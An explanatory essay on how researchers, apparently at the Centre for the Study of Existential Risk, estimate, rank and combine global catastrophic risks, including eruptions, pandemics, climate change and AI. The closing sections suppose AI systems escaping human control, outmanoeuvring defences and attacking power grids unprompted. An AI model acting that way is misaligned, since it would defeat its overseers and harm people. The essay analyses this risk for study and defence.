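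The two figures measure different events. Cassidy and Mani estimated the chance of a large eruption, while Ord estimated the chance that an eruption will lead to extinction or to a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In an earlier online essay, Cassidy and Mani declined to replace Ord's 1 in 10,000, saying that they first needed to understand how an eruption could bring down civilisation.

Their own figure comes from sulphur trapped in ancient ice, which suggests an eruption of about magnitude 7 every 625 years. That works out at 16%, or about 1 in 6, per century. For both figures to be right, roughly one such eruption in 1,700 would have to end in an existential catastrophe. The last magnitude 7 eruption, in Indonesia in 1815, killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and cooled the world by about a degree. Famine, uprisings and epidemics followed, but civilisation survived.

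Cassidy and Mani give reasons to think Ord's figure is too low. The ice shows that large eruptions are more frequent than he assumed, and studies they cite suggest that climate change could make the cooling after an eruption as much as 60% stronger. The world also depends far more on trade than it did in 1815. But even if these points raised Ord's estimate for volcanoes tenfold, it would only equal his estimates for nuclear war and climate change, and his estimate for AI would still be 100 times higher.

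### Estimating something that has never happened

Volcanologists can count past eruptions in ice cores, but there is no such record for AI. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, the Centre's SJ Beard, with Rowe and Fox (2020), examined how researchers estimate probabilities in such cases. They concluded that the best method depended on the purpose and that every method had a serious weakness.

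Researchers can work out how often asteroid impacts and eruptions have occurred, but this record can mislead, because nobody would be here to examine it if a past disaster had wiped out humanity. The absence of such a disaster is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears. GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a reply to the paper, also notes that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so researchers cannot work out their probability from past events.

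Another method splits an unprecedented disaster into steps and multiplies their probabilities. To take invented numbers, if there were a 1 in 100 chance that a laboratory worker caught an engineered virus, and a 1 in 10 chance that the infection then spread worldwide, the risk would be 1 in 1,000. Real probabilities are hard to agree on. Beard and his co-authors found that two analyses of influenza research had used the same simple model but reached answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. The arithmetic was clear in both analyses, but there was disagreement about the inputs.

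Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion. These included every source on AI, which, they wrote, many scholars of existential risk believe is the most significant danger. Expert opinion can be useful, and other sciences rely on it too, but they rated individual judgements "very low" for handling uncertainty and suspected that such judgements were popular because they are easy to produce. One of their examples was *Our Final Century*, by Rees, the Centre's co-founder. They treated his odds as the odds of human extinction, although he had written about the survival of present civilisation.

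Opinions from different fields are especially hard to compare. One researcher asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people, and at first they disputed that it could happen. He pressed them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and asked what such a disease would be like, and all but one then accepted the possibility. They still refused to let him quote them because they feared for their reputations. If AI researchers are more willing to discuss the end of the world, that may be part of why AI looks more dangerous than disease.

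In the survey that Ó hÉigeartaigh cited, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in early 2024, 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of them put it at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. These answers predate much of AI's recent progress, and they cannot show that AI is more dangerous than nuclear war or a pandemic because they concern AI alone.

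Beard and his co-authors wanted researchers to replace such polls with more structured methods, particularly for AI. One is the Delphi technique, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds. After each round they see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can change their own answers. This exposes weak arguments, though it can push people towards a false consensus. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applied the technique to AI with 272 experts from around the world. It set priorities only among the dangers of AI and did not compare them with pandemics, nuclear war or climate change.

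## Why do many of the Centre's researchers study how risks combine instead of ranking them?

Many of the Centre's researchers think that ranking dangers separately leaves out much of what could make any of them catastrophic. Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues point out in *Global systemic risk*, a report on the Centre's website, that one danger can worsen another, a small local shock can spread, and slow stresses can leave society less able to withstand a catastrophe. Researchers studying these connections have found defences that would work against several dangers at once. This approach is less useful for deciding what to fund first, and it may offer little protection against an AI system that escapes human control.

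### From hazards to weaknesses

The field began with lists of hazards. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review by two of the Centre's researchers for United Nations disaster officials and the International Science Council, traces how it changed. The early writers were mostly scientists alarmed by new technology, and the review treats Rees's *Our Final Century* as typical. These writers tended to start with one event and follow a single chain of causes, for example from nuclear war to burning cities, soot in the upper atmosphere and famine. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom then focused on how bad the outcome would be. More recent researchers come from many disciplines and look for the causes of catastrophe in the connections between systems.

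Sundaram and Mani mainly object to Toby Ord's estimates because a probability for pandemics does not show how a pandemic would kill everyone or what else would have to fail along the way, so it gives little idea of where to intervene. They also report the argument that speculative figures can lead governments to neglect a danger, but their example compares Ord's estimate for volcanoes with one by Cassidy and Mani that measures something different.

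An influential alternative came from outside the Centre's staff. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first presented at a conference the Centre held in 2016, borrowed a formula from the study of natural disasters:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Liu and colleagues write that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". An earthquake is a hazard, and buildings that collapse when the ground shakes are a vulnerability. Exposure depends on how many of those buildings stand in an earthquake zone.

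The formula is useful because it multiplies its factors, so halving a vulnerability reduces the risk as much as halving the hazard. A government that cannot prevent a volcanic eruption can therefore still reduce the risk by making the country better able to survive one. The formula can't be used to calculate a risk, because nobody can put a number on civilisation's vulnerability.

Liu and colleagues sorted vulnerabilities by how they arise:

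- Some come with being human, such as the need for a steady supply of food.
- Some result from inaction, such as the lack of a warning system for the largest volcanoes.
- Others are by-products of what people build, such as centralised power grids that all work in the same way.
- Governments keep some on purpose. The United States is prepared to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, although its warning systems can fail, because it believes this readiness deters enemies.

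Lawmakers can change how a country designs its power grid or controls its missiles, though not people's need to eat. The "boring apocalypses" of the title are collapses that happen slowly, through many such weaknesses, without any spectacular event.

### Three questions about any catastrophe

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues 2024, first published in 2018) took the idea further. Rees and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were among its six authors, and according to the Centre's own anthology, the paper has provided a framework for much of the Centre's research. It breaks a catastrophe into three parts: the critical system that fails, the way the harm spreads around the world, and the reason people fail to prevent or limit it. A critical system is anything humanity needs to survive in its current form, from a stable climate to hospitals.

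The paper's worked example is an asteroid. If nobody has the technology to deflect it, the impact throws up dust that spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for long enough to ruin food production. The table applies the same scheme to a nuclear war and to an AI-assisted attack on power grids, but those two rows are illustrations that do not come from the paper.

| Case | Critical system that fails | How the harm spreads | Failure of prevention |
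|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact (the paper's example) | Food production, for lack of sunlight | Dust in the atmosphere | Nobody could deflect the asteroid |
| Nuclear war (illustration) | Food production, for lack of sunlight | Smoke in the upper atmosphere | Leaders mistook a false alarm for an attack |
| AI-assisted attack on power grids (illustration) | Electricity, then water, health care and food distribution | Malicious software that copies itself from network to network | Operators left known flaws unrepaired and had no manual controls |

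Asteroid impacts, nuclear war and huge volcanic eruptions have different causes, but all three can cause famine by blocking sunlight. Avin and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider ways of producing food without sunlight, which would help in all three cases. Ranking risks by cause could easily lead governments to overlook this option. Large asteroid impacts are so rare that few governments would pay for emergency food to prepare for them alone, but the case is stronger when the same food would also help after a war or an eruption.

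The attack on the grids would cause hunger even though crops would keep growing, because pumps, refrigerators and payment systems would stop. Food produced without sunlight would be little help, and the factories making it might need power from the same grids. In all three cases, most people depend on food from far away. Local food stockpiles, with a plan for handing the food out without power or internet, would therefore be useful in every case, though they would help only for a while in a nuclear winter, which could last for years.

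### How a small failure grows

Twelve researchers, nine of them at the Centre, have since tried to explain why some shocks spread and others do not. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard et al., 2025), they use "amplification" to mean that a hazard does far more damage than its direct impact. For example, a single container ship, the Ever Given, blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Air travel amplified Covid-19 by carrying a local outbreak around the world, and the annual number of air passengers had doubled from two billion in 2000 to four billion in 2019.

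Connections also protect people, since a country with a bad harvest can import food. Arnscheidt and colleagues explain the trade-off with a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties them together, each ladder is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

With volcanoes, studying how risks combine can reveal dangers that a ranking by size alone would miss. Lara Mani and others at the Centre looked for places where volcanoes are close to shipping lanes, undersea cables and other vital infrastructure. Their work suggests that even a moderate eruption in one of these "pinch points" could disrupt the whole world.

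Arnscheidt and colleagues also stress "latent risk", which stays dormant until conditions change. For example, if people slowed global warming by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and a war or an economic collapse then stopped the spraying, the planet would warm very quickly. Another latent risk is that people have already burned most of the fossil fuel that is easy to reach, so the survivors of a collapse might be unable to repeat the Industrial Revolution. A disaster that left billions alive could therefore lead to extinction much later, though any account of life after a collapse is speculative.

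Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest speaking of global catastrophic risk in the singular, with AI, nuclear weapons and other threats as contributors to it. A hypothetical example shows the problem with calculating a separate total for each threat. Suppose a war alone would kill one billion people and a drought alone 500 million, but the two together would kill four billion because the drought had already emptied the grain stores. The combination adds 2.5 billion deaths that neither would have caused alone. Anyone ranking the two has to assign those deaths to the war or to the drought, or count them twice, and no choice is obviously right.

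### Climate change as a contributor

The best-known application of this approach is to climate change. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, gave four reasons to fear that warming could contribute to a global catastrophe:

- Changes in climate played a part in the collapse or transformation of many past societies.
- Warming could set off other disasters, such as wars or outbreaks of disease.
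- It could strain food, water and economies until they failed together.
- It could leave humanity unable to recover from something else, such as a nuclear war.

None of these requires the heat itself to kill everyone, so the argument is compatible with some scholars' view that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. A small-scale example is a cyclone that destroys a region's electricity supply shortly before a deadly heatwave.

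Kemp and colleagues supported the argument with projections. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. On a medium-to-high path for emissions and population, the number would reach about two billion by 2070. The researchers also cited a study of the four regions that grow most of the world's maize, which estimated the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production at 7% with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C.

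In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agreed that researchers should study the worst cases but thought these already received too much attention. They called the emissions path behind the figure of two billion implausible, because it assumes that the world will still rely heavily on coal in 2100 and have no climate policy. Under what they considered a more plausible high-emissions path, the world would probably warm by 2.1 to 3.5°C by 2100. They cited estimates that this would cost between 2% and 15% of global output, but still expected average incomes to more than double in most countries. They also warned that predictions of doom can do harm. Fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, for example, contributed to forced sterilisation and abortion in several countries.

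Part of the evidence from Burgess and colleagues was that the most extreme scenarios make up about half of all scenario mentions in recent UN reports on climate impacts. Kemp, Xu and colleagues answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting scenarios is a poor way to tell whether anyone has assessed the risk of catastrophe. A study can assume very high emissions but consider only crop yields, and not whether food shortages might lead to conflict between countries.

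The critics' point about emissions weakens the projections, since 4°C of warming by 2100 is outside the range the critics consider likely. Their economic figures are a weaker answer to the main argument, because Kemp and colleagues had already noted that the usual economic models of climate change leave out chains of events such as a failed harvest leading to a war. Nobody knows how likely such chains are, because hardly anyone has tried to model them.

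### AI as a danger that works through others

Liu and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI. They accepted that work on controlling a superintelligent machine was necessary, but thought it covered only the most direct way AI could cause a catastrophe. Their main example was AI-enhanced surveillance, which could help governments catch someone engineering a pathogen but could also help a dictatorship find and crush its opponents.

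Better surveillance by AI could also make nuclear war more likely, even if the AI works as intended and stays under human control. Nuclear powers deter attacks by hiding some of their weapons, for example in submarines, so that they can always strike back. If a rival's AI could find those weapons, their owner might fear losing them in a surprise attack and feel pressure to launch at the first warning. That would leave less time to check whether the warning was false.

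S. M. Amadae, the Centre's director, has studied the reasoning that keeps governments in such situations. Arnscheidt and colleagues cite her earlier work to argue that governments defend their nuclear arsenals as rational strategy, and that this thinking can itself encourage dangerous behaviour. Two rivals might both be safer if neither used AI to speed up decisions about launching missiles. But if each assumes the other will exploit any delay, each has a reason to use it.

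AI could enable more people to do serious harm in biology and cybersecurity, as members of the Centre warned in the 2018 report on malicious use. In Liu's formula, this raises the hazard. AI can also raise vulnerability. Arnscheidt and colleagues expect farms to come to depend on it, which would make a failure of the technology more damaging. They also argue that well before AI matches human abilities in general, it could contribute to a catastrophe by destabilising economies or adding to nuclear and biological dangers.

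Liu and colleagues also worried about politics. Automated cyberattacks, propaganda and the loss of jobs to machines might never cause a catastrophe themselves, but they could destroy the trust that countries need to cooperate on climate change or pandemics.

These mechanisms are plausible, but neither paper estimates how much AI adds to the risk of a nuclear war or a pandemic. The papers do show that a separate figure for AI depends on which risks are counted under AI. Ord, for example, discusses AI-assisted pathogens under pandemics.

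### The case against ranking by expected value

Cremer and Kemp object to measuring catastrophes by lost future value. Their objection applies to any ranking by expected value, which multiplies a disaster's probability by the value it would destroy. When that value includes all future generations, it can outweigh everything else.

If a trillion people could live in the future, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, more than a famine programme certain to save 500,000. If only 100 billion could live, the same project would save 100,000 lives on average, fewer than the famine programme. The ranking of the two therefore depends on the size of the future population, which nobody knows, and on the moral claim that preventing people from ever existing is as bad as letting living people die.

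Cremer and Kemp consider this approach too flawed and risky to rely on. They recommend a wider range of methods and democratic deliberation for studying catastrophe when people are unsure which values are right. Deliberation would give more people a say in the values, but a citizens' assembly would still have to judge probabilities to decide whether a pandemic or a nuclear war was the more urgent problem.

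The researchers also looked at funding. By 2021 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million to projects on global catastrophic risks. Not all the AI grants concerned existential risk. Still, by giving about twice as much to AI as to pandemics, a single funder had in effect set priorities.

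### Choosing what to fund, and the problem of an AI that escapes control

The main practical difficulty for the systemic approach is that funders and governments still have to choose what to prioritise. Avin and colleagues acknowledged that a defence does not deserve priority merely because it works against several dangers, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of those dangers also matter. An official choosing between emergency food and nuclear disarmament would need at least a rough estimate of how likely a nuclear war is, and critics of ranking distrust estimates of that kind.

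Arnscheidt and colleagues propose looking for "leverage points", where a modest effort could greatly reduce the risk. One example is the computing power needed to build advanced AI, which governments might be able to regulate. Looking for these points means asking which action would help most rather than which danger is worst, and the answer is closer to what an official needs to know. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet compared leverage points across the main dangers, and that talk of a "global system" can obscure who is responsible, when only nine states have nuclear weapons and a handful of companies lead the race to build advanced AI.

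Loss of control over AI presents a different problem, because an AI system that planned better than people might find ways around defences. Food stores and robust power grids work against a volcano because it cannot adapt to them. Liu and colleagues conceded that some hazards are so great that reducing vulnerability hardly matters, and that people can only tackle the hazard itself. Their examples were exotic, such as a physics experiment that makes the Earth uninhabitable, and did not include AI. Yet they described a superintelligent machine as one that would outmanoeuvre any human attempt to control it, which would seem to put it in the same group.

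The published schemes are little help with AI that escapes human control. Liu and colleagues listed "misaligned" AI among the vulnerabilities that people maintain on purpose, although hardly anyone would want to lose control of it. Avin and colleagues classified eight scenarios, which include AI used as a weapon but not AI that escapes its makers' control. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of that classification, later judged loss of control to be the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction.

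General resilience could still help against less capable systems. If AI agents attacked a power grid without being told to, operators who could run it by hand would limit the damage, just as they would if criminals had attacked it. But if a system could defeat every such precaution, people would have to act before it was built or released, by learning to give it safe goals, testing it, or deciding not to build it. Liu and colleagues offered their approach as a complement to such direct work on hazards, but they did not suggest how to divide a budget between the two.
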